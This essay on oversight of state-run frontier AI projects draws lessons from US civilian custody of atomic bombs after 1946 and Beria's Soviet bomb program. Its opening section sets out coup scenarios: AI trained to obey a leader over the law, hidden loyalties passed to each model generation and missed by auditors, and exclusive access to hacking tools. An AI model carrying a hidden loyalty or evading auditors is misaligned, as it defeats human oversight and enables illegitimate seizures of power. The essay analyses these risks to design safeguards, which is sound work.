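# Accountability Structures for State-Run Frontier AI Projects

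## What a state-run frontier AI project is and how it could be captured

A state-run frontier AI project is an effort to build the most capable artificial intelligence of its day, with a government making the main decisions, whether or not it owns the companies that do the work. Such a project is captured when one official or faction gains the power to use it for their own ends, free of the checks meant to bind them. Accountability structures are the rules, offices and mechanisms that constrain the people in charge to prevent capture. Examples include a rule that several officials must approve a step, a duty to inform a legislature, and a law that protects officials who object.

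### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the label passes to new systems every few months. Developers produce these systems, or substantially change them, through training runs. A training run is a long computation on many thousands of specialised chips that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and needs only enough chips to run it, so a thief would target the weights. Someone who wanted to change how the model behaves would interfere with its training.

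A frontier AI system is expensive to train but can be copied cheaply, so one successful training run could yield an entire workforce. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can pay. They also calculate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a person, if such systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does.

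Most accounts of capture assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would go far beyond them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the views of Christiano, an alignment researcher who sees a one-in-three chance of AI able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil sees around a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029,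 and has a median date of 2040 for full automation.

### Degrees of state control

A government can gain a great deal of control over AI development without owning any of it. The least intrusive way is through the terms of a contract. An army buying an AI planning tool, for instance, can require a version that runs on its classified networks and follows its rules of use. Security requirements give the government more control over how a company operates. US defence contracts already require suppliers to protect sensitive information on their own networks, and a government could extend such requirements to model weights, even deciding which engineers may access them.

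In 2026, American politicians and executives began to openly discuss government shareholdings in AI companies. In June, President Trump appeared open to partial government ownership of AI firms, an idea that *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traced to common ground with Senator Bernie Sanders. By early July, OpenAI head Sam Altman was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), which relied on the *Financial Times*. *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House.

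Soft nationalization is the usual name for government control of AI firms through contracts, rules, security demands or shareholdings, without full ownership. The most extreme form of government control is a single government project that gathers the leading researchers, chips and models under one authority. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the atomic bomb, is a clear example, and a congressional commission has called for an AI version of it. How much control the United States will take is unclear, but the president's announcement of a "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026 shows the government's interest (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

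The steps on this scale do not measure control very well. A 5 percent shareholding gives the state some money and perhaps a chance to voice its views, but on its own it would not let an official order a training run. A security contract that lets an official decide who may use the strongest model could give the state far more power without any shares. A project is state-run when officials decide what the developers train, whose instructions the resulting systems follow, and who gets to use them.

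### Three routes to capture

Seizing a state has always taken many helpers. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a conversation with Filan, Davidson distinguished two ways of doing it. In a military coup, officers use troops to overthrow the government. In an executive coup, a leader already in office packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the laws until nothing constrains the leader. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades before it became authoritarian.

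Either way, people have to cooperate. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which describes the main task of military coup plotters as shaping what soldiers expect of one another. Soldiers do not want to shoot their own countrymen, and they want to end up on the winning side. So the plotters take a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and hope nobody contradicts them. A tenth of an army can be enough if the rest stays in barracks. Cooperation can also fail after a coup. Davidson recalled that after one military coup in Ghana, discontent across society was so deep that the new rulers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. Forethought says even coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

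The worry is that advanced AI could do the helpers' work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this might happen, all of which require systems much more capable than those that existed when they wrote in April 2025. They use "loyalty" to mean whose instructions a system is trained to follow.

**AI staff loyal only to the leader.** In one of the Forethought scenarios, the military buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state argues that forces should obey their commander-in-chief. Under great pressure to deploy quickly, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which should prevail when they conflict. In some circumstances the robots will then carry out an illegal order. Replacing the soldiers removes people who would have refused such an order. It also removes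 uncertainty about whether the rest of the army would go along, and that uncertainty is useful to any democracy.

The commander-in-chief argument is hard to answer. Nobody has expected drones to check whether orders are lawful, because their human operators have been responsible for that. Davidson told Filan that this default could continue after the operators are gone. He thinks the US Constitution was plainly designed to limit a president's personal control of the military. But its drafters did not foresee a robot army, and he is not confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid one that answers to the president alone. He also argues that it would be enough for a tenth of the machines to obey the plotter if the others defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis.

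Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, since military and government systems would attract scrutiny and considerable pressure to make them obey the law. A war or an emergency would weaken that scrutiny. The civilian version of the route also needs no robots. A popular president orders AI systems deployed throughout the executive branch, has them put presidential directives first, and continues despite press outcry and resignations by officials. The resignations have little force because the president was already replacing those officials with AI.

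**Loyalties hidden in the models.** Davidson told Filan that a head of state has little need to hide an AI's loyalty, because a head of state can demand obedience openly. Hidden loyalty is more useful to someone who controls the technology but has no lawful claim to command the army, such as the director of an AI project. The longest Forethought scenario is about such a director. In 2030 the US government merges frontier development into "Project Prometheus" and gives its director, the fictional Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then begins to fear what the Pentagon will do with the technology, and orders his AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty to him into every new model. Each generation passes it on to the next. Security testers find nothing, because nobody outside the project has AI of comparable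 strength, and the military soon fields drones, tanks and communication networks that will obey Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House.

Planting a hidden loyalty takes technical work. In a laboratory staffed by humans, the engineer asked to do it might refuse, or a colleague reviewing the code might notice and report it. The work would also take time. In this story, AI researchers that obey Reeves do the work instead, so no one refuses or reports it, and it takes much less time.

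How likely this is depends on whether inspectors can detect hidden loyalties. Experimenters have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, but in 2025 Forethought judged that the deception developers could train into models was basic and easy to discover. Detection will also improve, and hiding a loyalty may not stay easier than finding one. The argument rests on the narrower claim that outside auditors will probably have weaker AI than the project they audit, and less access to its training data than they need. That gap is wider when a national project has no equally capable rival.

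**Exclusive access to powerful capabilities.** Officials with exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities could seize power without tampering with a model. In one scenario, a government centralises AI development on security grounds and restricts the most dangerous capabilities, so that only a small group of senior officials, including the president, can use the most advanced hacking tools. Meanwhile, the military is replacing soldiers with machines. When the legislature opposes the president, he uses the tools to break into a wide range of military systems at once. He disables some, uses the others to impose martial law, and disbands the legislature.

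An attack like that would ordinarily take teams of specialists to find weaknesses in one system after another. Any of them could refuse or talk to a journalist, and the work would take long enough for someone to notice. Forethought treats raising a private army as a variant of this route. Building up military force has always been slow and hard to hide because it needs so many workers. AI that designs weapons and runs automated factories could make the buildup quick, with no workers to expose it.

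Access to the strongest models would narrow for ordinary reasons. Rules that keep a dangerous model away from terrorists also keep it away from most employees, while the head of a project or of a state can insist on unrestricted use. Once AI does the research, human researchers no longer need the strongest models for their jobs. Davidson was less sure that exclusive access could lead to a takeover than that a robot army could. He told Filan that the obvious way to use such access would be to ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the military. Whether someone could take over a country without that step depends on how much one believes a superintelligent system could do with a few factories. He thought openly loyal military AI would be enough by itself, and that the idea was an easy one to come up with.

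These are scenarios. The historical evidence behind them is solid, but it covers only how coups by people succeed and why they fail. The claim that machines could replace the people a coup normally needs gets stronger or weaker with each year's progress in AI.

### Why government ownership does not settle the matter

Public ownership would transfer this power from company heads, who answer mainly to boards and shareholders, to officials who also command the police and the army.

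Seizing power would be harder for the head of a company than for a president. The company head would have to get compromised systems into weapons that the state buys and tests, or build a private force without being noticed by a government that has a real one. Davidson could think of no arms manufacturer that had turned its own weapons on its government. He suggested to Filan that this is because manufacturers need soldiers to use what they make, and because several rival firms supply any large military. AI might remove both obstacles, but a president does not face them in the first place. The president already has lawful command of the armed forces, as well as the authority to classify whatever the project does.

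A single national project also removes some outside checks. When several developers have similar strength, one company's models can monitor another's, and an auditor can compare them. Forethought points out that a lone project has less reason to share its best systems because it doesn't compete for customers, and that a flaw or hidden loyalty in its models would reach every agency that depends on them. Forethought does see benefits in centralisation, including less racing between firms, more money for safety and better protection against theft, but would still avoid it unless other dangers made it necessary.

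*AGI and World Government* (2026), also from Forethought, makes the opposing case. It starts from the possibility that AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, in which case whoever controls the first project might become a de facto world government. If that could happen, the institution in control should be fit to hold political power, and a company is a poor candidate. Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for that purpose. The AGI might simply follow the chief executive. If it followed the company's formal structure instead, the chief executive could still outwit the board, collude with it or start to ignore it. Even if none of that happened, the largest shareholders, who are a small fraction of society, would hold the power. Democratic government has at least been tested, and it has a far better claim to rule. In practice, a government that saw a private firm nearing such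 power would probably step in anyway, and a hasty takeover would be worse than a planned one.

These are good arguments, although the institute calls the note work in progress and its conclusions weakly held, and does not say that a government project would be better overall. It also concedes that a private company is the least likely of the possible builders to end up ruling, because its own government is stronger, can monitor it, and can take control of it by force. A government project has no comparable authority above it. Other countries could threaten war or withhold the components that chipmaking requires, but these are crude ways to restrain a president. Partly for this reason, the note prefers a project run by several democratic governments to a project run by one.

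The case for a government-run project depends on elections, courts and legislatures, so it holds only to the extent that these can oversee the project. A secret program run from one office could face less scrutiny than an ordinary company with rivals, a board and a regulator. The checks themselves may also not last. Davidson told Filan that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but executive coups much less well, and named Hungary as a recent case of a leader gradually removing checks on power.

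### Four questions for any arrangement

So legal ownership matters less than the details of who can do what. Four questions cover most of these details, and they apply to a bomb program or a set of cryptographic keys as well as to an AI laboratory.

Some acts in an AI project are dangerous enough that it matters who must agree to them first. These include starting a training run, changing whose orders a model follows, copying the weights, and using a model with its safeguards removed. If one person can order any of these and machines do the work, nobody else is in a position to refuse.

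Hidden loyalties and private use of a powerful model both depend on outsiders not knowing about them, so it matters whom the project must tell about its decisions. It also matters how many people are told, whether they are told before or after a decision takes effect, and whether they have the expertise to check the information and the freedom to act on it.

It matters who can dismiss the officials whose consent a leader needs. If the leader can fire an official and appoint a replacement the same afternoon, the consent requirement is only a formality.

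The best evidence of whether a rule works is what happened when a leader badly wanted something it prevented. A rule may work well for decades among people who have no wish to break it, so a clean record is weak evidence if the rule has never been tested in this way.

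## Civilian control of the atomic bomb under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In 1946 Congress moved the American atomic bomb program from the Army to a new civilian commission, an early case of a government taking a secret weapons project away from the people who ran it. For the next two decades, the commission and the armed forces divided the bombs and argued about how many each should hold.

### The Manhattan Project's chain of command

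General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, and only about eight people, counting the president, stood above him. The Top Policy Group set broad policy. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists its five members as the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall. They had too many other duties to supervise Groves closely, so Stimson proposed a separate committee of seven or nine. Groves wanted three members because he could keep three people well informed, according to *Military Policy Committee*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. He got three, one each from the Army, the Navy and the wartime science office.

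Groves also oversaw security inside the project. According to a history of American counterintelligence on the Federation of American Scientists website, Major John Lansdale set up a system in which each regional Army command chose an officer who reported directly to Lansdale, bypassing the command's own intelligence staff and commanding general. Lansdale reported to Groves.

This narrow chain of command produced a working bomb in under three years. After the war, officers could point to that success when arguing against civilian control.

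### The May–Johnson and McMahon bills

The first proposal for a peacetime agency, the May–Johnson bill of autumn 1945, would have put a part-time board over a full-time administrator and deputy. Serving military officers could sit on the board. The administrator and deputy were meant to be civilians, but the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the president could appoint officers to these posts in some circumstances. A general might then have run the program day to day under a part-time board, much as Groves had.

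Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other laboratories revolted against the bill, complaining that it gave the new agency broad, undefined powers and that nothing in it backed up its instructions to promote science and the general welfare. The *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), quotes a 1948 article by Byron Miller on how the law passed. Miller wrote that some people saw a simple choice between war and peace, while many scientists expected more of the arbitrary decisions and uncomprehending bureaucracy they associated with the Army. A few people, he wrote, feared that officers with authoritarian training would not respond to the public.

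Like the 1946 Act, the May–Johnson bill would have created a civilian agency, though one that military officers could more easily have come to dominate. Opponents called it a military bill, which the historian Alex Wellerstein says in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) was not entirely true.

Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill ruled out that possibility by requiring five full-time civilian commissioners. Senator Arthur Vandenberg then won an amendment that gave the armed forces a formal voice through a Military Liaison Committee. He did not want "a single closed door" to that committee or to the congressional committee the Act also created. McMahon's bill became law on 1 August 1946.

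### What the Act provided

Under the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and chose the chairman. Three commissioners made a quorum, and none could hold another job. The commissioners had for-cause protection, meaning the president could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but not for disagreeing with him. This protection was weaker at first because the Act, as originally written, ended all the first commissioners' terms after two years, so a president who disliked them could have waited and nominated five others. Later terms lasted five years and ended at different times. The general manager, who ran daily operations, had no such protection.

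The commission owned all fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private owners of either had to give them up in return for compensation. Companies could operate the plants under contract, subject to frequent inspection. The commission also took over the Manhattan Project's bombs, factories, technical data and contracts. Without a presidential order, the Army could not keep its own program and had to get any bombs from the commission.

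Two outside bodies advised the commission. One of them, the General Advisory Committee, consisted of nine civilians whom the president appointed for six-year terms. It met at least four times a year and advised on scientific and technical matters, but could not block the commission's decisions.

The Military Liaison Committee had more power. The secretaries of War and the Navy chose its members, and the commission had to consult it on anything the committee considered relevant to military uses, including making and storing bombs. The commission and the committee had to keep each other fully informed. If the committee thought the commission was harming the armed forces' ability to do their job, it could take the matter to the two secretaries, and either of them could take it to the president, whose decision was final. The commission had no similar right of appeal against the president.

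Section 6 set out the president's powers. The commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The president could also direct the commission, "from time to time", to deliver weapons or fissile material to the armed forces for whatever use he thought national defense required, and he could authorize the armed forces to make the weapons themselves. He needed no one's agreement for either step, and the section did not require him to give reasons or wait.

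The Act also limited who could learn enough to object. It created a category of restricted data that covered almost everything about making atomic weapons, unless the commission released it. Nobody could have access to this data without an FBI investigation. Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States was punishable by death if a jury recommended it. By 1949 McMahon himself was unhappy with the secrecy. In a speech that the Federation of American Scientists recounted in *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he said only the commissioners, high-ranking officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred.

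### The request that Truman refused

The commission took over the bombs in the last weeks of 1946. On 3 April 1947 its chairman, David Lilienthal, shocked President Truman with a briefing on the stockpile. The written report left the number of bombs blank, and Lilienthal said aloud that there were about 13. None of them was assembled, and no competent team existed to assemble them.

The armed forces had already begun to ask for custody (physical and legal possession) of the weapons. In the autumn of 1947 the head of the Military Liaison Committee, General Brereton, wrote that the forces could not be ready to use the bombs at all times unless they held them. Lilienthal replied that only the president could change the arrangement. The commission's stated reasons for keeping the weapons were mostly technical. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs were too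 complicated for soldiers to maintain. Wellerstein thinks Lilienthal's journals suggest other motives: Lilienthal believed the military was far too eager to use the bomb, and he wanted the new commission to defend its jurisdiction from the start.

General Kenneth Nichols, who had been Groves's assistant, drafted the fullest version of the military's case in 1948. He argued that authority should run directly from the commander-in-chief to the fighting units, and that it had to cover their weapons as well as their soldiers. If two authorities controlled one function, he warned, confusion over who should act might leave an essential step undone. His argument was serious, and it is close to the head of state's argument in Forethought's robot-army scenario.

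The decisive meeting took place at the White House on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) lists Defense Secretary James Forrestal's four reasons for transferring the whole stockpile to the military. He argued that split control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, that people who would use a weapon had to handle it regularly, that the military could place the bombs where they would be needed, and that its experience would improve later designs.

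Lilienthal set the technical questions aside and called custody a matter of national policy. His journal, excerpted in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), records that he also read out the clause on presidential transfers, arguing that Truman could hand over the weapons in an emergency and so did not need to do it in advance. The Air Force secretary, who wanted military custody, compared the bomb to goods that improve when salesmen hear customers complain. The Army secretary, Kenneth Royall, said it made no sense to spend 98 percent of the atomic budget on weapons and then not use them. Truman told the Air Force secretary that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. According to Forrestal's note, the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), the president also said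 that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it.

Truman told his cabinet two days later that he had refused the request. In his public statement of 24 July, he described custody of atomic weapons as a proper function of the civil authorities (Truman Library, 1948). But he had told Forrestal that he might look at the matter again after the autumn elections.

Custody mattered especially that summer because nobody had settled who could order an attack. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, points out that the Act did not address the question. In May, Royall had suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might authorize the use of atomic bombs themselves. NSC-30, a policy paper to which Truman gave tacit approval in September 1948, reserved the decision for the president. Until then, the strongest barrier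 to the military making that decision itself was that it had no bombs.

### How the bombs passed to the military

The commission kept legal custody of the bombs but came to rely on soldiers for the work. From June 1949, military teams inspected and maintained the bombs at the storage sites under civilian supervision. One permanent site, called Baker, had eleven commission employees and about 500 military personnel, some 200 of them guards. The eleven civilians could not have stopped the soldiers from taking the bombs. The commission did not have enough staff to run the sites alone and did not plan to hire more. Bradbury's technical objection was no longer persuasive.

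The first permanent transfers involved only parts of bombs. The bombs of that period had a removable nuclear core, without which they could not produce a nuclear explosion. In June 1950 Truman gave the armed forces 90 assemblies without cores for training. Over the following months he let them move other coreless assemblies to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers. The commission kept the cores in the United States, ready to be sent by fast aircraft if the president ordered it.

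Truman released the first cores in the spring of 1951, during the Korean War. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, somehow learned that the Joint Chiefs had asked for a small number of complete weapons, and he telephoned the White House. Truman invited him over on 6 April, but had already decided to approve the request. He named the Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, as his personal representative for custody, and the weapons reached Guam in late June. A summary that a White House aide forwarded ten years later, in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961), quotes Dean as calling this the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" over part of the war reserve. At least one other commissioner considered the commission's custody an empty concept.

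Split custody was supposed to make it difficult for the president to take the weapons, but in this case it failed as soon as Truman wanted them. Dean kept his job, and the protection against dismissal made no difference, because Truman could take the weapons without dismissing anyone.

In September 1952 Truman approved a general rule, recorded in *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952) in Foreign Relations of the United States. The president would authorize the secretary of defense to use the weapons. The Defense Department would hold every weapon overseas, plus as many at home as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness", and the commission would keep the rest. The rule set no limit on how many weapons the department could hold at home for these purposes.

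President Eisenhower applied the rule generously. In June 1953 he released enough cores to match the assemblies the forces already had at sites under full American control. In December 1954 he approved plans to spread weapons across bases at home and abroad. His approval letter reserved each later transfer for his own decision. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson's message to the Joint Chiefs was looser and mentioned further approval only for additional components. The Pentagon's custody history found no sign that anyone objected to the difference.

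The commission opposed giving up thermonuclear weapons, and in August 1955 Eisenhower did let it keep custody of every weapon above 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. But he also wanted those weapons on military bases and ships, so the commission had to send civilian custodians to live there. The custodians depended largely on military communications to reach their own headquarters. The Joint Chiefs complained that they slowed everything down, and Wilson wrote in April 1956 that the double arrangement served no real purpose.

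The compromise that followed preserved civilian custody largely in name. From June 1956 the commission let military officers act as its custodians aboard ships, and from February 1957 it did the same at every base where the large weapons were kept ready for use. The custodian was usually the commander of the base or ship, so the same officer held the bombs on the commission's behalf and would be responsible for using them in a war.

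In April 1956 Eisenhower agreed that every finished weapon would pass to the military automatically in a defense emergency, which a senior commander could declare without asking him. In 1960 he narrowed this rule so that only the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority could order the transfer. He also gave advance permission in 1956 to use nuclear weapons in the air defense of the United States.

Very few people could tell how far the transfers had gone, because papers about them circulated in two sets, one with the text and the other with the numbers. Even the president's copy of the letter had no figures, and an aide, General Goodpaster, held the key to the figures.

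| Date | Share of the stockpile in military hands | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to spring 1950 | None, apart from short loans for training | Pentagon custody history |
| January 1953 | A few dozen of about 1,000 bombs | Wellerstein |
| October 1954 | About 45 percent, counting all the military's requests | Belk |
| February 1959 | About 82 percent | Pentagon custody history |
| 1960–61 | More than 90 percent | Belk |
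| Mid-1966 | About 94 percent | Pentagon custody history |
| March 1967 | All finished weapons | Pentagon custody history |

The military's share of the weapons jumped in 1959, when Eisenhower gave up the 600-kiloton limit and transferred all the weapons at operating bases to the military. This share rose while the total stockpile grew from 56 weapons in mid-1948 to 12,305 in mid-1959.

By 1966 the commission no longer wanted custody of nuclear weapons. That July its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing the last 1,800 or so it held to the military, which would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. President Johnson agreed in February 1967. The stockpile peaked that year at 31,255 warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010).

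### What split custody achieved

Wellerstein gives the best case for the arrangement. He thinks Truman and Lilienthal were right to distrust the military's enthusiasm and to treat the bomb as special, and he suspects that a more casual attitude to atomic strikes could have been disastrous in Europe or Asia. The events of 1948 support him. During the Berlin crisis, the military unanimously asked for the whole stockpile, when no written policy reserved the decision to use it. Because of the Act, Truman only had to refuse a request. If the Army had inherited the bombs from Groves, he would have had to take them away from commanders who already held them. The Act also gave him a civilian agency whose chairman would argue the other side in front of him.

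The objection is that these arrangements restrained generals but not the president. The commission could not refuse or delay a transfer, and it had no right to advance notice. Dean got his warning in 1951 by luck. Split custody survived in 1948 because Truman wanted it to, and Lilienthal won partly by reminding him that he could end it at any time. Physical separation did make an attack somewhat harder to launch. An attack order in 1947 would have taken weeks to carry out and involved many people, giving them time to object. But most of that delay came from unassembled bombs and untrained crews, and both the commission and the military worked hard to eliminate it.

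These two views are compatible. The Act's drafters were worried about the Army, and they made the president the judge between the Army and the civilians. They included no safeguard against a president who was himself the danger. Even the check on the Army depended on what the president wanted. When Eisenhower decided that some commanders should be able to use nuclear weapons without asking him, he could give them both the permission and the bombs.

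Wellerstein attributes the erosion of civilian custody to many small decisions rather than a single one. He points to the growing Soviet threat and to later commissioners who fought less hard for civilian control than Lilienthal had. Designers also began to seal the core inside the bomb, which left civilians no separate part to hold back, and electronic locks came into use only later. Wellerstein adds that designers could have kept the parts separate if anyone had made civilian custody a priority.

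Readiness was a real need by the late 1950s, when the time for a decision had shrunk from hours to minutes. But it was also a convenient argument for the people who wanted the weapons, because they were the ones who judged how much readiness the country needed. When the Joint Chiefs asked in June 1952 to store bomb parts in more countries, the president replied that the numbers he had already approved should be enough, unless the services had overstated how quickly they could fly the rest out. The Joint Chiefs asked again, and by June 1954 they had permission to keep complete weapons in West Germany.

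A civilian agency that held the weights of a frontier AI model on these terms could refuse to give them to a general or a cabinet secretary, but it would have to hand the weights over as soon as the president ordered it to. If the weights were later returned, the agency could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy, whereas the Guam bombs could have been counted if Truman had ordered them home.

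## The Soviet bomb project under Beria and Party control of AI in China

Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin gave Lavrentiy Beria, who already ran the secret police and the labor camps, almost unlimited authority over the Soviet bomb program. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let civilians and generals argue in front of the president, but Beria faced no such opponents, and for almost eight years only Stalin could overrule him.

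### The Special Committee

On 20 August 1945, the Soviet State Defense Committee created a nine-member Special Committee chaired by Beria. The other members included Georgy Malenkov (one of Stalin's closest deputies), the head of the state planning agency, and the physicists Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. Under the committee, a new First Main Directorate ran the laboratories, mines and factories.

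The committee determined the money, workers and materials the directorate needed, and the planning agency had to put them in the budget as special expenditures. The directorate did not have to register its staff with the finance authorities. Beria also took charge of foreign intelligence work on the bomb. Nobody could interfere in the directorate's work or ask about it without special permission from the State Defense Committee, which Stalin chaired. Five leaders received the full decree, and everyone else on the distribution list got only the clauses that concerned them.

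Beria's committee formally came under the government after the State Defense Committee dissolved in September 1945. *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, by Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, describes it as an independent body that in reality answered directly to Stalin. It settled some matters itself, and when it needed a government decision, it sent a draft order straight to him.

In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only 400 more people for the bomb project, the historian David Holloway said in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). By 1951, according to official figures, the project involved more than 600,000 people, including about 200,000 in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium, and over 200,000 in construction.

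Prisoners did much of the construction for the Soviet bomb project. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who arrived at the secret weapons laboratory KB-11 in 1949, described the site as a "symbiosis" of a modern research institute and a large prison camp, according to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*. When about 50 prisoners escaped in an uprising, three divisions of Interior Ministry troops surrounded and killed them.

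The scientists had high wages, extra food and good housing, but little power to refuse. Kurchatov and the two heads of KB-11 had to report to the committee every month. In late 1945 Kapitsa complained to Stalin about Beria and asked to leave the project. Stalin agreed, but Kapitsa lost his institute the next year. Stalin also limited Beria's power. In January 1946 he put someone else in charge of the Interior Ministry, so that Beria kept the bomb project but no longer commanded the police directly.

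### The hydrogen bomb charge

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Malenkov became premier. Beria became one of his first deputies and took back the Interior Ministry, which had absorbed the state security service. On 26 June Beria's colleagues had him arrested at a meeting of the Presidium, the top decision-making body of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU). The Presidium abolished the Special Committee the same day. From 2 to 7 July the Central Committee, the larger body to which the Presidium formally answered, held a plenum (a full meeting) to hear the case against him.

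Malenkov told the plenum that Beria had ordered preparations for the first hydrogen bomb test entirely by himself. *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, by the historian Joseph Torigian, also cites Vasily Makhnev, a Special Committee official who claimed that Beria had made decisions about KB-11, heavy water and rocket tests without the knowledge of the Central Committee or the government. Makhnev added that Beria had kept the military away from the bomb and that "we were powerless to do anything".

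Both men had reasons to say this. They were founding members of the Special Committee, so they had to explain why they had not objected earlier. Malenkov had also been Beria's close ally, and as premier he led the government that Beria had supposedly bypassed. Part of Makhnev's story is also doubtful. If he meant that Beria had founded KB-11 on his own, the archives contradict him, because Goncharov and colleagues print the April 1946 government order that established it.

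Nobody at the plenum tested the evidence. The Presidium had sent an official named Shatalin to search Beria's office for the atomic directorate's papers. In the 3 July minutes (CPSU Central Committee, *Beria is Condemned*, 1953), Shatalin says almost nothing about the papers. He lists the women's clothing he found in the office and reads out a bodyguard's statement about Beria's affairs, to laughter in the hall.

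The plenum's resolution, which Marxistarkiv's *Sovjetiska partiledningen om utrensningen av Berija* reprints in Swedish, called Beria an agent of international imperialism who planned to bring back capitalism. It accused him of putting the police above the Party and tapping its leaders' telephones. Its list of charges does not include the hydrogen bomb, but this omission proves little because the text went out to Party organizations while the test was still secret.

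The charge concerning East Germany is easier to check. Malenkov raised Germany on the first day of the plenum, according to the CPSU Central Committee's *Transcript of the CPSU CC Plenum Meetings Regarding Beria's Views* (1953), and the resolution accused Beria of wanting to turn East Germany into a bourgeois state. Eighteen months later, according to the CPSU Central Committee's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), Nikita Khrushchev said that Malenkov had been "entirely together" with Beria on the issue. Khrushchev had a motive to say this because he was then pushing Malenkov out, but Torigian reports that historians who have used the archives also find that Beria's position was close to that of his colleagues.

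Beria could not answer the charges in person because his colleagues kept him locked up, although Party rules gave him the right to attend. In his *Letter from Beria to Malenkov, 1 July 1953*, he apologized for his behavior toward Malenkov and said he had worked only to keep the new leadership together. He later told the court that he had meddled in other people's work and tried to make himself popular, but denied trying to seize power. One of his eight judges, Marshal Kirill Moskalenko, had helped arrest him. Beria died in December, the day he was sentenced.

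The most believable part of the charge is that Beria kept other leaders ignorant. Sakharov, who had nothing to gain from the purge, wrote in his memoirs that Malenkov had known nothing about the thermonuclear work before the arrest, which shocked him. The 1945 decree had made it official policy to keep leaders ignorant in this way. It is also plausible that Beria ordered the test preparations alone, since his committee had always settled some matters by itself and he no longer had Stalin to ask. But the evidence that he did so comes from men who needed him to be guilty.

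The most alarming suspicion about Beria, that he might use the atomic bomb or threaten to use it in a coup, has the least support. Torigian quotes Holloway as writing that there had been some anxiety about this, but finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup at all. Beria's accusers also did not object to the hydrogen bomb test itself, which went ahead on 12 August.

Malenkov was Beria's superior but could not safely dismiss him. Khrushchev later wrote that Beria could have ordered his guards to arrest the other leaders as soon as they raised the question of removing him. So the plotters turned to the army, which had suffered badly from police purges. One marshal refused to help. Other officers waited in the next room and seized Beria on a signal, and that night thirty armed officers replaced the Kremlin guards. Moskalenko brought two tank divisions into Moscow, and troops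 surrounded the Interior Ministry's buildings. The plotters broke the Party's rules and succeeded because the police were unwilling to fight the army.

### The new ministry and the warheads

On the day of Beria's arrest, the government moved the First Main Directorate into a new ministry with a deliberately dull name, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. The ministry remained secretive, but according to a CIA account of Cold War atomic intelligence, it came to resemble the other ministries of the arms industry, and purges reduced the number of security police in the nuclear complex.

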